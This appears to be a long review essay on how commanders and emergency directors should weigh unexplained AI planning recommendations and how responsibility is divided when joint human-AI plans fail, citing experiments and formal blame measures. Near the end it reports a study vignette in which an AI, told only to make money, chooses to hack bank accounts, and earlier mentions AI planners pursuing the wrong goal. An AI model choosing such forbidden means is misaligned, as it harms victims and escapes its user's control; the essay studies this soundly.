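|---|---|---|---|
| Would have chosen much the same | 80 | 78 | 98% |
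| Would have rejected it | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 90 | 90% |

A commander who knows only the 90% will trust the tank plan too much. She also needs to know the 60% and how the commanders' own plans did in the same 20 exercises. If eight of those plans were sound, she has some reason to prefer the system's plan, but if 15 were, she should prefer her own. An authorising body could collect these figures by playing out both plans in a wargame, although the results would never be conclusive.

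The commander can also check parts of the recommendation. In a similar tank example, Simpson suggests that the system may have intelligence that the town contains almost no enemy infantry, and may have calculated that tanks could reach the enemy's positions before the enemy finishes preparing them. He thinks these assessments may be hidden from the commander. But if the system can report even the first, she can send a drone over the town to check it. The rule against leading with tanks exists because of enemy infantry, so without the infantry there is little reason to follow it.

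Simpson points out that a surprising plan almost always moves risk from some soldiers to others. Even if the system reports nothing and the commander doesn't understand the software, she can see that the tank crews would bear more of the risk, and she can ask whether the bridge is worth it.

A plan can also be surprising because the system has the wrong goal. In simulated dogfights that Simpson describes, an AI beat human pilots 5–0, partly by taking head-on shots, which pilots' training forbids and which risk a collision. An AI planner that maximised the chance of taking the bridge might similarly propose a plan that loses more lives than the commander would accept. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning in Go, but Simpson accepts that outside games, the choice of what a system should maximise matters a great deal.

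### An enemy that adapts

Simpson considers the objection that the commander will have trained with the system and will know its record. He agrees that she should, but doubts that the record is enough. The value of a planning system depends on how well it predicts the enemy, and nobody trains against the real enemy. The enemy also adapts its tactics and equipment once the fighting starts.

This supports Simpson's view that commanders will have to trust such systems to some extent, but it weakens his conclusion about responsibility. The authorising body tested the system before the campaign. If the enemy has since begun to hide infantry in cellars, the commander will probably find out first. Simpson says that once she has confirmed that the system suits the situation, she has little left to do except accept its recommendation. But against an enemy that adapts, confirming this is a large part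 of the job, and she has to do it again for every operation. So although the authorising body can answer for the tests, she is responsible for her judgement that they still apply.

The duty to comply has a similar weakness. It depends on the military knowing that the system's plans are better, and Simpson admits that nobody can know this about a particular surprising plan. Nobody can find out afterwards either, because the army carries out only one of the plans. An army could still know that the system does better on average, just as an insurer knows which drivers crash more often without predicting any one crash. That knowledge would support a duty to comply in situations like those in which the system was tested, but much less in a new kind of war.

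Simpson also defends the duty by comparing soldiers with patients. A patient may refuse a treatment because nobody can explain why the AI recommended it, and accept a worse outlook as a result. In Simpson's view, a commander can't make that choice for her soldiers. They accepted a high risk when they joined, and she owes it to them to keep that risk as low as the mission allows.

Neither the residents of a flooded county nor the civilians in the town agreed to anything like this. The emergency director therefore has more reason than the commander to prefer a slightly worse plan that she can explain to the people it affects, unless many of them would die as a result. A river also doesn't react to a plan as an enemy would, so her record from drills is a better guide to the next flood than an army's exercises are to its next war.

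### Knowing what one is doing

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Simpson, who accepts that an approved system may cause a wrongful death for which nobody is to blame. They want victims to have someone they can fairly blame, partly because people take more care when they may be blamed. They doubt that developers or accreditors can always be fairly blamed, because even careful testers often can't foresee a particular bad output. A person should therefore usually make the decision, and must know enough to be responsible for it.

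They express this as a knowledge condition: a person is morally responsible for a decision only if she is in a position to know what she is doing under the descriptions that matter. For example, a woman flips a light switch and, through a fault that nobody could have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour. She knows she is turning on the light but couldn't know that she is electrocuting anyone, so she isn't directly responsible for the electrocution. Likewise, a commander who adopts the tank plan without an explanation knows she is sending tanks through a town, but she may be unable to know whether she is exploiting a weak point or sending the crews into an ambush.

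In the paper's main example, a personnel manager called Herbert ranks an applicant, April, among the best three, but an accredited AI system leaves her out of its top three. Herbert's reasons for favouring April, such as her excellent grades and her work experience abroad, are good but not conclusive. The system may be biased against Black women, or its ranking may reflect the fact that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice will be arbitrary whether or not he follows the system.

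Baum and colleagues conclude that an AI adviser that gives no reasons is of little use. If it agrees with Herbert, the decision-maker in their example, he would have made the same decision without it. If it disagrees and his own reasons aren't conclusive, he can't tell whether he or the AI is right.

Baum and colleagues are too quick to dismiss agreement. If a human staff and an AI system work from separate reports and both recommend the infantry plan, the commander has some reason to be more confident in it. Their point about disagreement is more serious. Simpson would respond by looking at the system's record, and Baum and colleagues accept that a record can sometimes settle a disagreement. But often the person and the system have equally good records, or a record is hard to establish.

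They therefore want systems to give reasons for their recommendations, so that the person can find out what a disagreement is about. It may be about a fact. If the system treats the town as empty and the commander believes it isn't, she can send someone to look. The disagreement may instead be about what follows from the facts. Both may predict a few enemy soldiers, but the system may treat reaching the bridge early as worth the likely losses while the commander doesn't. Reconnaissance can't settle that, so she has to judge it herself.

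A person may need to know more than which change would have produced a different recommendation. Suppose the system would have chosen infantry if the road had been mined. The commander then knows that mines affect the recommendation, but not whether the system treats them as a danger to the crews or only as a delay.

This proposal works only if the reasons given are the ones that produced the system's output, and with language models they often aren't. Baum and colleagues recognise this difficulty for complex systems and suggest approximating such a system with a simpler one that behaves the same way in similar cases. They also allow exceptions, for instance when there is no time to explain.

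### Good reasons from elsewhere

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that AI decisions need normative reasons, which show why an act is right. They distinguish these from motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, and deny that a person needs the system's own reasons. An appeal judge reviews the reasons that a trial judge gave and usually doesn't ask what motivated that judge. Babic and colleagues also argue that people can trust a reliable and justifiable system even if nobody can explain it. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol, although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain.

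Being justifiable requires more than Simpson's general reliability. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple system that allocates donated organs by fair criteria, except that it lowers a patient's chances for driving a red sports car. Nobody should trust this system, even though everyone can understand it. A hospital could also use an opaque system and still defend a patient's place in the queue by citing medical need and the chance of a successful transplant. Babic and colleagues think people, not software, should supply such justifications, which they say are probably required on the battlefield.

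This works well for organs, because a hospital can look at many patients and ask whether the overall pattern is fair, but a campaign plan is a single decision. The comparison with paracetamol is also weak in war, because an enemy can adapt to a plan. Antibiotics are a closer parallel, because bacteria evolve resistance and doctors have to keep checking that the drugs still work.

The commander most needs to find a good reason for the tank plan. If a drone shows that the town is empty, she has one, and she can use it whatever led the system to propose the plan. If she finds no such reason, she can still justify relying on the system by its record, but she can't give the tank crews a reason specific to this plan.

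Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that the final decision must be explainable even if the system isn't. One of his reasons is practical. A system's accuracy says little about the quality of the final decisions, because people will accept some of its outputs and reject others, often the wrong ones. Another is that people affected by a decision need its reasons in order to challenge it. He recommends giving AI systems tasks in which nobody has to accept or reject a finished answer:

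- A hospital system for sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty. The doctors can then explain their diagnosis by the test results.
- In a breast cancer screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and a warning from either led to further tests.
- A health insurer's system pays the claims that score highly. An employee decides the remaining claims without help from the AI.

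The commander could likewise treat her system's tank plan as a suggestion and ask what she would need to find out before accepting it. If she needs to know the state of the main road and six large buildings, her scouts can check them. She can then explain the plan to the crews without mentioning the AI.

Meeting Buijsman's test takes time, and some plans may not be able to meet it before they are adopted. Experts understood AlphaGo's move 37 only later, when they could see how the stones worked together. A plan like that would fail the test even if Simpson were right that the commander should follow it. Such plans are probably rarer in strategic planning than in Go, because a staff often has days to examine a recommendation and can ask the system which later moves it expects.

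### When the reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that reasons often don't single out one best option. Someone choosing between becoming a lawyer and a clarinettist may have good reasons for both. Neither career need be better, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. The assumption until now, that either the commander or the system is mistaken, may therefore not hold.

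Kozlovski's military example is a mutiny over unpaid wages and poor conditions. The officer in charge can negotiate with the mutineers or punish them, and must balance values such as justice, deterrence and reconciliation. Kozlovski finds it absurd that a system could calculate the ideal response, because these values can't be measured in a common unit.

A true explanation of an AI's proposal may not explain enough. Kozlovski imagines an AI meal planner that recommends a banana instead of a pear because bananas are creamy. When the user asks whether creaminess is better than sweetness, the system answers that it isn't, and that creaminess was simply a reason to choose the banana. This shows that the banana was an acceptable choice, but not why the system chose it over the pear. The same answer would be much worse if the system were choosing which of two patients should receive an organ. The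 doctor would need to know what trade-offs the designers had built into the system.

He also criticises Baum and colleagues' request that systems report how strongly each reason counted. A system that uses thousands of variables may not have a few main reasons, and exact weights can make the choice look more precise than it is.

If tanks are faster, infantry is safer and both plans are reasonable, the commander can reject the AI's plan without claiming that it is wrong. She has no duty to comply, because Simpson's duty applies only when the AI's plan is better. Kozlovski mentions the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that a person in this position can give herself a reason to choose an option by committing to it. For example, the commander might commit to putting her soldiers' safety ahead of speed and explain her choice that way.

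Not every disagreement is a matter of preference. If the tank plan would take the bridge sooner and with fewer deaths, the commander can't defend the infantry plan as equally reasonable. But if the system shows her only one plan, she may not realise that she has a choice. The system should also show the best alternatives and their trade-offs.

### Do explanations help people catch bad advice?

In their proposal, Baum and colleagues assume that people can use explanations to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Experiments on whether people can do this have mostly been discouraging, although few of them involved planning.

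Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. This still improved their accuracy because most of the advice was right. If the system had usually been wrong, following it more often would have made them less accurate.

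Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. People followed the overall advice more often when they saw that the two agreed, although by design agreement was no sign of accuracy in the experiment. Seeing the two disagree did not change how often people followed the advice. A commander who hears that satellite images and radio intercepts both support a plan should therefore ask whether advice has been more accurate in the past when such sources agreed.

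Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, thinks explanations are the wrong approach for the armed forces. An explanation shows how the AI reached its answer, but not how to reach the right one. People who already know how to find the right answer don't need the explanation, while others will mainly be impressed by the system's apparent effort. Ryseff would rather have soldiers learn a system's strengths and weaknesses by working with it repeatedly in realistic exercises.

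People can often check an answer they couldn't have found themselves. A planner may be unable to schedule forty convoys but can easily see whether two of them need the same bridge at the same time. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. An explanation for a commander should therefore direct her to things she can check.

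In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to trust it more. These links were fairly weak and don't show which caused which. Some participants used the explanations critically, treating logical mistakes as a warning.

Explanations may also help when a system gets worse. Buijsman describes an experiment by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it after its accuracy fell. A commander could likewise keep relying on an AI after a change in enemy tactics has made it less accurate.

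A good record can also make people careless. Buijsman reports that Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. Experienced recruiters were more likely to ignore the AI's advice, which helped them when they had the weaker system but hurt them when they had the better one. The commander's experience could likewise protect her from a poor system or stop her from benefiting from a good one.

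### Deciding first

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand the system and those that make them consider the evidence for themselves. One remedy of the second kind is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. According to *AI Watchdog*, such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people relied less on bad suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong. The most effective measures were often the ones people found most frustrating.

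These measures don't always work. *AI Watchdog* mentions an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

Deciding first can also make people too stubborn. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues that Buijsman describes, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the answer of an AI that was 86% accurate and could change their minds. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Their final accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 55.5% for people who had no AI, and far below what they would have achieved by always following the AI. The War College team that nearly lost its game did the opposite and stuck to the machine's first answer.

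A commander knows more about tactics than most people know about fake hotel reviews, and she has a staff to argue with, but her seniority may make it harder for her to change her mind. The percentages therefore don't carry over to her, though she could plausibly make either mistake. She could reduce the risk of both by writing down her own plan and reasons first, and then investigating each important difference from the AI's plan. There is some evidence for this approach. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which combining explanations with reflection reduced over-reliance and made people's decisions more accurate.

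### What the commander can honestly say

Suppose the commander has done all this and adopts the system's plan, but still doesn't understand why it recommends the tanks. She can't honestly say she knows the plan is the best one. She also shouldn't present the system's stated reasons as a true account of how it produced the plan.

She can tell the crews how often the system was right when experienced commanders disagreed with it, and why she thinks its record still applies to this enemy. She can describe what she checked, such as the buildings along the route. She can also explain how she has prepared for the system to be wrong, for instance by keeping infantry close behind the tanks, and why the bridge is worth the remaining risk.

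If she has no such record, has checked nothing and has no fallback, she can say only that an approved system recommended the plan. On Simpson's view, this may spare her the blame. But it gives the crews very little reason to accept the danger, so if she has another plan that she can defend, she should choose that one.

If she overrides the system, she may be able to cite information it lacked, such as a patrol's report from an hour ago, or evidence that the enemy has changed since the tests. Or she may say that both plans were reasonable and that she preferred fewer casualties to an earlier arrival.

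A commander who rejects the system's plan will sometimes only be able to say that it looked wrong to her. If commanders who rejected the system's surprising plans usually did worse than the system, that is a poor answer to the families of soldiers who died on the slower route. If nobody has recorded how those commanders did, her twenty years of experience are a respectable reason, and she can say so openly.

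The result won't show whether she was right, because nobody will know how the other plan would have gone. Her reasons will therefore be easier to judge fairly if she writes them down before the operation begins.

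## How is responsibility divided between the human and the AI when a joint plan fails?

A commander who wrote down her reasons before an operation can explain her part in the plan. If the plan fails, people will also want to know how large that part was compared with the AI's. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to calculate this, and psychologists have asked members of the public whom they would hold responsible. The answers vary widely, mostly because "how responsible was she?" can mean several different things.

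### Whose vote made the difference?

Under the simplest test of causation, the counterfactual test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. By this test, the emergency director's approval caused the bridge accident, because the bus would not have crossed without it.

The test fails when there were more causes than the outcome needed. Suppose five planners vote 5–0 for a plan that goes wrong. No planner could have stopped it by voting the other way, so by the simple test nobody's vote caused the failure. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by letting other facts change too. Roughly, a vote counts as a cause if it would have been decisive in some variation on what happened. They then measure how far away that variation is:

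degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the vote decisive. After a 5–0 vote, two other planners would have to switch sides before one more switch could defeat the plan. So *k* is 2, and each planner's degree is 1/3. After a 3–2 vote, each of the three winners was already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The two who voted against the plan have a degree of 0.

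The three winners' degrees add up to 3, so degrees of responsibility are not shares of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later account of the measure, warns that it "does not act like probability at all". Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, because the measure ignores people's intentions and the alternatives they had. It also gives a planner who studied the plan for a week the same 1/3 as one who never opened it.

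The measure becomes misleading when an AI has influenced every vote. Suppose all five planners read the same AI draft, and each would have voted against the plan if the draft had mentioned the weak bridge. A calculation that includes only the votes assigns each planner a degree of responsibility of 1/3 and the AI none. If the calculation also includes the draft as a cause, the draft's degree is 1, because changing it alone would reverse all five votes. The result therefore depends on which causes the calculation includes.

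A low degree of responsibility can look reassuring. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults, since a degree of 1/3 means that two other parts would have to fail as well. That works for five planners who each studied the bridge separately, but if all five relied on one draft, they can all be wrong for the same reason. Before counting their votes, an inquiry should find out what each planner had read.

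*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter test, under which a person is responsible only if she had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever everyone else did. No member of a five-person committee that decides by majority has such an action, so none of them is responsible, even after a 3–2 vote. A director with a veto always has one. The test reflects her authority well but ignores what she knew, and she had no particular reason to veto the bridge route.

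### What the person knew

Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame. This is her average degree of responsibility across the situations she thought possible before she acted, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

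The degree of blame depends heavily on which beliefs go into the calculation. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if it is calculated from his own beliefs, but high if it is calculated from the beliefs he should have had after reading the medical literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. Likewise, a planner may have been certain of the weight limit that an AI took from an old file. If everyone in her office knew that such files were unreliable, she should have been less certain. The formula can't determine what she should have known, which is usually what people disagree about.

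Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, take a more direct approach. They ask how much avoidable risk a person added:

blameworthiness = (*p* − *q*) × (*N* − *c*)/*N*

Here *p* is the chance of harm from what she did, *q* is the chance of harm from an alternative, and *c* is how much more the alternative would have cost her. If the alternative was no safer, the result is zero. If there were several alternatives, the one that gives the highest result counts. The larger *N* is, the less cost excuses her.

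The cost term is there because people rarely blame someone for refusing to give up his life to save another person. It also matters in planning, since a two-day review of an evacuation plan does little harm in spring but could be disastrous when the river will flood tomorrow. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of *N* is somewhat subjective, so two fair-minded people could reach different figures for the same director.

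### The hasty reviewer

Suppose an AI's evacuation plans are bad 10% of the time. A bad plan fails if the county adopts it, and a good one succeeds. A careful reviewer catches 60% of the bad plans, while a hasty one catches only 20%. For every 1,000 plans, this gives:

| | Careful review | Hasty review |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans from the AI | 100 | 100 |
| Bad plans caught | 60 | 20 |
| Plans that fail | 40 | 80 |
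| Chance that any given plan fails | 4% | 8% |
| Chance of failure if the plan is bad | 40% | 80% |

A hasty review raises the chance of failure by 0.04 if no one knows whether the plan is bad, but by 0.4 given that it is bad. The reviewer's lawyer would cite the smaller figure, and the injured passengers' lawyer the larger one.

The 0.04 suits decisions that people make in advance. It measures what a careful review is worth to the county, and it is the reviewer's blameworthiness for hurrying if the cost of taking care is negligible. If that cost is half of *N*, her blameworthiness falls to 0.02. The county can also use the 0.04 to compare precautions. For example, cutting the AI's share of bad plans from 10% to 5% would reduce failures as much as replacing the hasty review with a careful one.

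The 0.4 measures how well a careful review protects against a bad plan when the AI has made a mistake. An authorising body that relies on human reviewers as a safeguard needs to know this figure, and could measure it by planting bad plans in training exercises.

The passengers also want to know whether a careful review would have prevented their accident. They know that the plan was bad and that the hasty reviewer missed it. If a careful reviewer catches everything a hasty one does and more, she would have caught 40 of the 80 plans that failed, so the probability is one half. That probability will be different if the two kinds of review tend to catch different mistakes.

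Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case. A farmer sprays insecticide, which raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbour $300, so the expected damage from spraying is $30 before anyone is ill. If the neighbour does catch a cold, there is a one in three chance that he would not have caught it without the spraying, so the expected damage is then $100.

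If the AI in the review example improved until only 1% of its plans were bad, hurrying the review would add just 0.004 to the chance of failure. But after a failure, the chance that a careful review would have prevented it would still be one half. A reviewer who says she hurried because the system is nearly always right has a real reason, which gets stronger as the system improves. The victims of a rare failure may still find that reason hard to accept.

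### Dividing the avoidable risk

So far, the AI's 10% has been fixed, but someone may have been able to reduce it. Suppose better testing by the supplier would have cut it to 5%. With poor testing and a hasty review, the chance of failure is 8%. Fixing either problem would lower that to 4%, and fixing both would lower it to 2%. The supplier and the reviewer could therefore have avoided 6 percentage points together, but each could have avoided 4 alone, and those individual amounts add up to 8, which is more than the joint total.

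The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, removes the double counting. It averages what each party adds to the result over every order in which the parties could be added. Poor testing adds 2 points to the risk of failure if the review is careful (from 2% to 4%) and 4 points if the review is hasty (from 4% to 8%), so the supplier's share is 3 points. The reviewer's share is also 3. Neither party is responsible for the remaining 2 points, because the risk would have been 2% even if both had taken care.

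Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, divide responsibility according to how much each agent could have lowered the chance of failure. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have given the first car an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 12%, a reduction of 88 percentage points. The first car is assigned 64 of those points and the second 24, because the first was better able to prevent the crash.

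By the same logic, an expert who rushes a review bears more responsibility than a novice who does the same. That seems fair, since the expert had a better chance of catching the mistake. But it could also make experts reluctant to review plans, and an organisation that used such figures to punish people would have to consider that risk.

Calculating blame for each person separately can also miss a failure by the whole group. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where all the fish will die if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he thinks his own restraint would make no difference, and he overfishes too. Each has a blameworthiness near zero, although as a group they are clearly to blame.

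Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group's blame, which depends on how far its members could have reduced the risk by coordinating and how hard that would have been. They then use the Shapley value to divide this blame among the members. If the fishermen had no common language, coordinating would have been very hard and the group would bear little blame. Five staff officers who privately doubt an AI's plan, but each expect the others to accept it, are in a similar position, except that they share a language and could have coordinated in one meeting.

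### When the AI decides whether to ask

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) apply the idea of avoidable risk to systems that decide alone when they are confident and ask a person when they are not. They treat the choice to use such a system as blameworthy to the extent that it makes wrong decisions more likely than if people decided everything, with a discount for the time or money it saves.

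For a particular mistake, they ask whether a person deciding without the AI would have made it too:

| Would a person alone have made the mistake? | Did the AI ask for help? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The person who decided |
| Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed the rule for asking |
| No | Not considered separately | The AI and whoever designed the rule for asking |

The second row is surprising, because asking would have changed nothing. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin reply that a responsible system should always consider that a person might help. This makes the row a judgement about how the system ought to behave rather than a measure of what it caused. The first row is similarly odd, because the person is responsible for a mistake she could not have avoided. That is reasonable if "responsible" means she should answer for the decision, but harsh if it means she deserves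 blame.

The last row doesn't fit much of hybrid planning, because an AI may ask for help and, in the same message, suggest an answer that misleads a person who would have done better alone. Something like this happened to the War College team that nearly lost its game after adopting the machine's first plan. In such a case, the rule for asking for help is not at fault, and the person may be partly to blame for accepting the suggestion. The framework is better suited to a system that sorts easy cases from hard ones than to a team that works with an AI throughout.

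It also gives responsibility to "the AI". If today's systems can't have a duty to give anyone reasons, the passengers need to know which person or institution will answer for the AI's part.

### How much the person adds

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures a person's average contribution to decisions over many cases. Douer and Meyer reject 1/(*k* + 1) for this purpose because it applies to a single past event with known actions, while a designer needs to consider many uncertain future events. People and machines also usually do different jobs that depend on each other, unlike voters with equal votes.

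Their measure uses entropy, which expresses how unpredictable something is. A choice that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that always goes the same way has an entropy of 0. The human share is

H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

where *Z* is the final decision and *Y* is the AI's output. The lower part is the entropy of the decision. The upper part is the entropy that remains for an observer who already knows what the AI said. If the director always follows the AI, nothing remains and her share is 0. If the AI's advice has no bearing on what she decides, her share is 1.

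Suppose the AI recommends the north road and the south road equally often, and the director overrules either recommendation 10% of the time. The decision has 1 bit of entropy, and about 0.47 bits remain once the AI's advice is known. Her share of the responsibility is therefore about 47%, although she changed only one decision in ten.

This measures how much influence the director had, not how well she used it. A director who rolled a ten-sided die to decide when to overrule the AI would also score 47%. Douer and Meyer's own calculations exclude such random choices by assuming a rational person who makes the best use of the machine's advice. Even under that assumption, a director who spent hours checking each recommendation and agreed every time would score 0.

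In one application of the measure, a weapon classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. When the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20%. When it is more than three times as good, the share is close to 0. When they are equally good, the share is 40–60% if both are accurate and 60–80% if both are poor.

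The operator's share of the responsibility also depends on her values. Even when the system is three times as good as she is, her share can rise from under 10% to 40–50% if she weighs the possible mistakes very differently from its designers. For example, a commander who cares far more about civilian deaths than the designers did has good reason to overrule the system more often.

Douer and Meyer conclude that giving a person the final decision doesn't guarantee that she has much effect on it. They warn that she may bear the legal and moral responsibility for failures to which she contributed very little. Their simple model ignores time pressure and assumes that neither the person nor the machine improves or gets worse. The weapon example also assumes that the operator knows how good the machine is. The model needs a long series of similar decisions, so it might work for approving convoy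 routes but not for a one-time campaign.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model in two laboratory experiments. Participants classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The predicted human share of responsibility correlated strongly with both participants' measured share and how much they felt they had contributed. The exception was participants who were bad at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it too little and so took on more responsibility than was best, which shows that a larger human share is not always better.

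### Whom the public holds responsible

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Some read that the team was a person and an AI system, and others that it was two people. The story didn't reveal which member was at fault. Participants then rated how responsible one human member was, from 0 to 100.

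The human received 7 to 14 more points of responsibility when the partner was an AI. This happened whether participants judged someone else or imagined themselves in the team, and also when the failure was a minor filing error that only made colleagues work overtime. The result is surprising because people usually like to avoid blame, and an AI seems easy to blame.

People don't always put most of the responsibility on the human. In the first study, participants who imagined working with an AI gave themselves an average of 48 points, slightly under half of the scale, compared with 41 for those with a human colleague. In the other studies, the human with an AI partner averaged between 56 and 66.

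Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is that people see an AI as less free to decide, which leaves the human as the one who could have acted differently. In the second study, this perception statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point difference in ratings. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because participants rated each member's freedom after assigning responsibility, so the first answer may have influenced the second.

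The researchers did not publicly register their methods and analysis before running the four studies. All four were about bank loans, and nobody's career was at stake. A commander at a real inquiry might be less willing to take responsibility than someone imagining a job at a bank.

If the effect does carry over to planning, it would worsen the problem Douer and Meyer describe. As an AI improves, the person working with it contributes less to the decisions, yet the public may hold her more responsible than if she had worked with a colleague. An army that pairs a junior officer with a very capable system and has her sign every plan could be setting her up to take the blame.

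### Who chose the harmful means

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies about an AI system that stole money by hacking bank accounts. Participants knew who had done what, and they rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

In the second study, some participants read that the user had told the AI to make money by hacking accounts. They rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. Others read that the user had only told the AI to make money and that the AI had chosen to hack. They rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50. When the AI also chose the goal, the ratings were almost the same, at 73 for the AI and 49 for the user. Ratings of how much each party had caused the loss followed the same pattern.

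The middle case most resembles a commander who sets an objective and lets an AI choose the course of action. The comparison is loose because hacking is obviously wrong, while most bad plans are only unwise. But it suggests that the public may put most of the blame on the AI if the AI clearly chose the harmful part of the plan.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack accounts, participants rated the person's blame at about 94, 20 points higher than for an AI that had made the same choice. Even when the AI gave the complete order to hack and the person only carried it out, participants blamed the person more, apparently because they expected a person to refuse.

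How the story was told also affected how much participants blamed the user. They blamed the user less when the story mentioned a developer who had skipped safety tests, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Another version described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. When the AI had chosen the means, this description reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing.

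### Why the findings conflict

Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether people blame humans or machines more. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which participants blamed self-driving cars more than the humans involved, blamed a farming robot less than a person or company that made the same decision, and blamed humans and AI about equally in healthcare.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) also found similar levels of blame for humans and AI. The study consisted of two surveys of about 200 people each on bail, the decision whether to release a defendant before trial. Participants read about real defendants and learned whether each had reoffended within two years. In one survey, a human or an AI advised a judge, who followed the advice, and in the other, a human or an AI made the decision.

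These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared different things:

| Study | Comparison | What participants knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | A person with an AI partner and a person with a human partner | The team made a mistake | More responsibility for the person with an AI partner |
| Carro and Lagnado | The person and the AI in the same incident | Who chose the goal and the means | More blame for the AI when it chose the means and carried them out, otherwise more for the person |
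| Lima and colleagues | A person and an AI in the same job | The advice or decision and what the defendant did later | Similar blame |

All three could be true of the same failed plan. Before the inquiry, when people know only that an officer and an AI worked on the plan together, they may lean towards blaming the officer. If they then learn from the records that the AI picked the disastrous route without being told to, they may turn against the AI. So what an organisation records, and how soon it publishes it, could affect whom the public blames. However, none of these studies was about military or civil planning, and the size of any such shift is unknown.

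### Why blame does not settle who owes reasons

Lima and colleagues asked participants about eight kinds of responsibility. Participants agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker, whether a person or an AI, should justify the advice or decision. They agreed least that it should be blamed or have to pay compensation.

The other answers formed two clusters. One covered the task itself, the authority and skills for it, and the duty to oversee it, all of which participants attributed more to people than to AI. The other covered causation, blame, praise and compensation. The expectation of a justification belonged to neither cluster, so it seems people can want reasons from someone without blaming them or thinking the task was theirs.

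The surveys don't show whom people would ask to justify a joint decision. When the AI was an adviser, participants rated only the adviser, not the judge who followed the advice. Participants who agreed that an AI "should justify" its advice may have meant only that they want systems that can give reasons. Both samples were also younger and more liberal than the American public.

The example with the supplier and the reviewer gives better grounds than a survey for separating blame from the duty to give reasons. Each was responsible for 3 of the 6 avoidable points, but it would be absurd for each to give the passengers half an explanation. The reviewer owes them a full account of why she hurried, and the supplier owes them a full account of why it didn't test the system better.

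A director who almost never changes the AI's plans has little influence over them, but the council can still ask her why she kept approving them. She may have a good answer, such as that the plans were sound. If the real reason is that she had four minutes for each plan, the council should then question whoever arranged the work that way.

Blame also depends on things unrelated to anyone's reasons. If a supplier's diagram shows its system as two boxes instead of one, the public may blame the user less, even though the user's reasons for relying on the system haven't changed.

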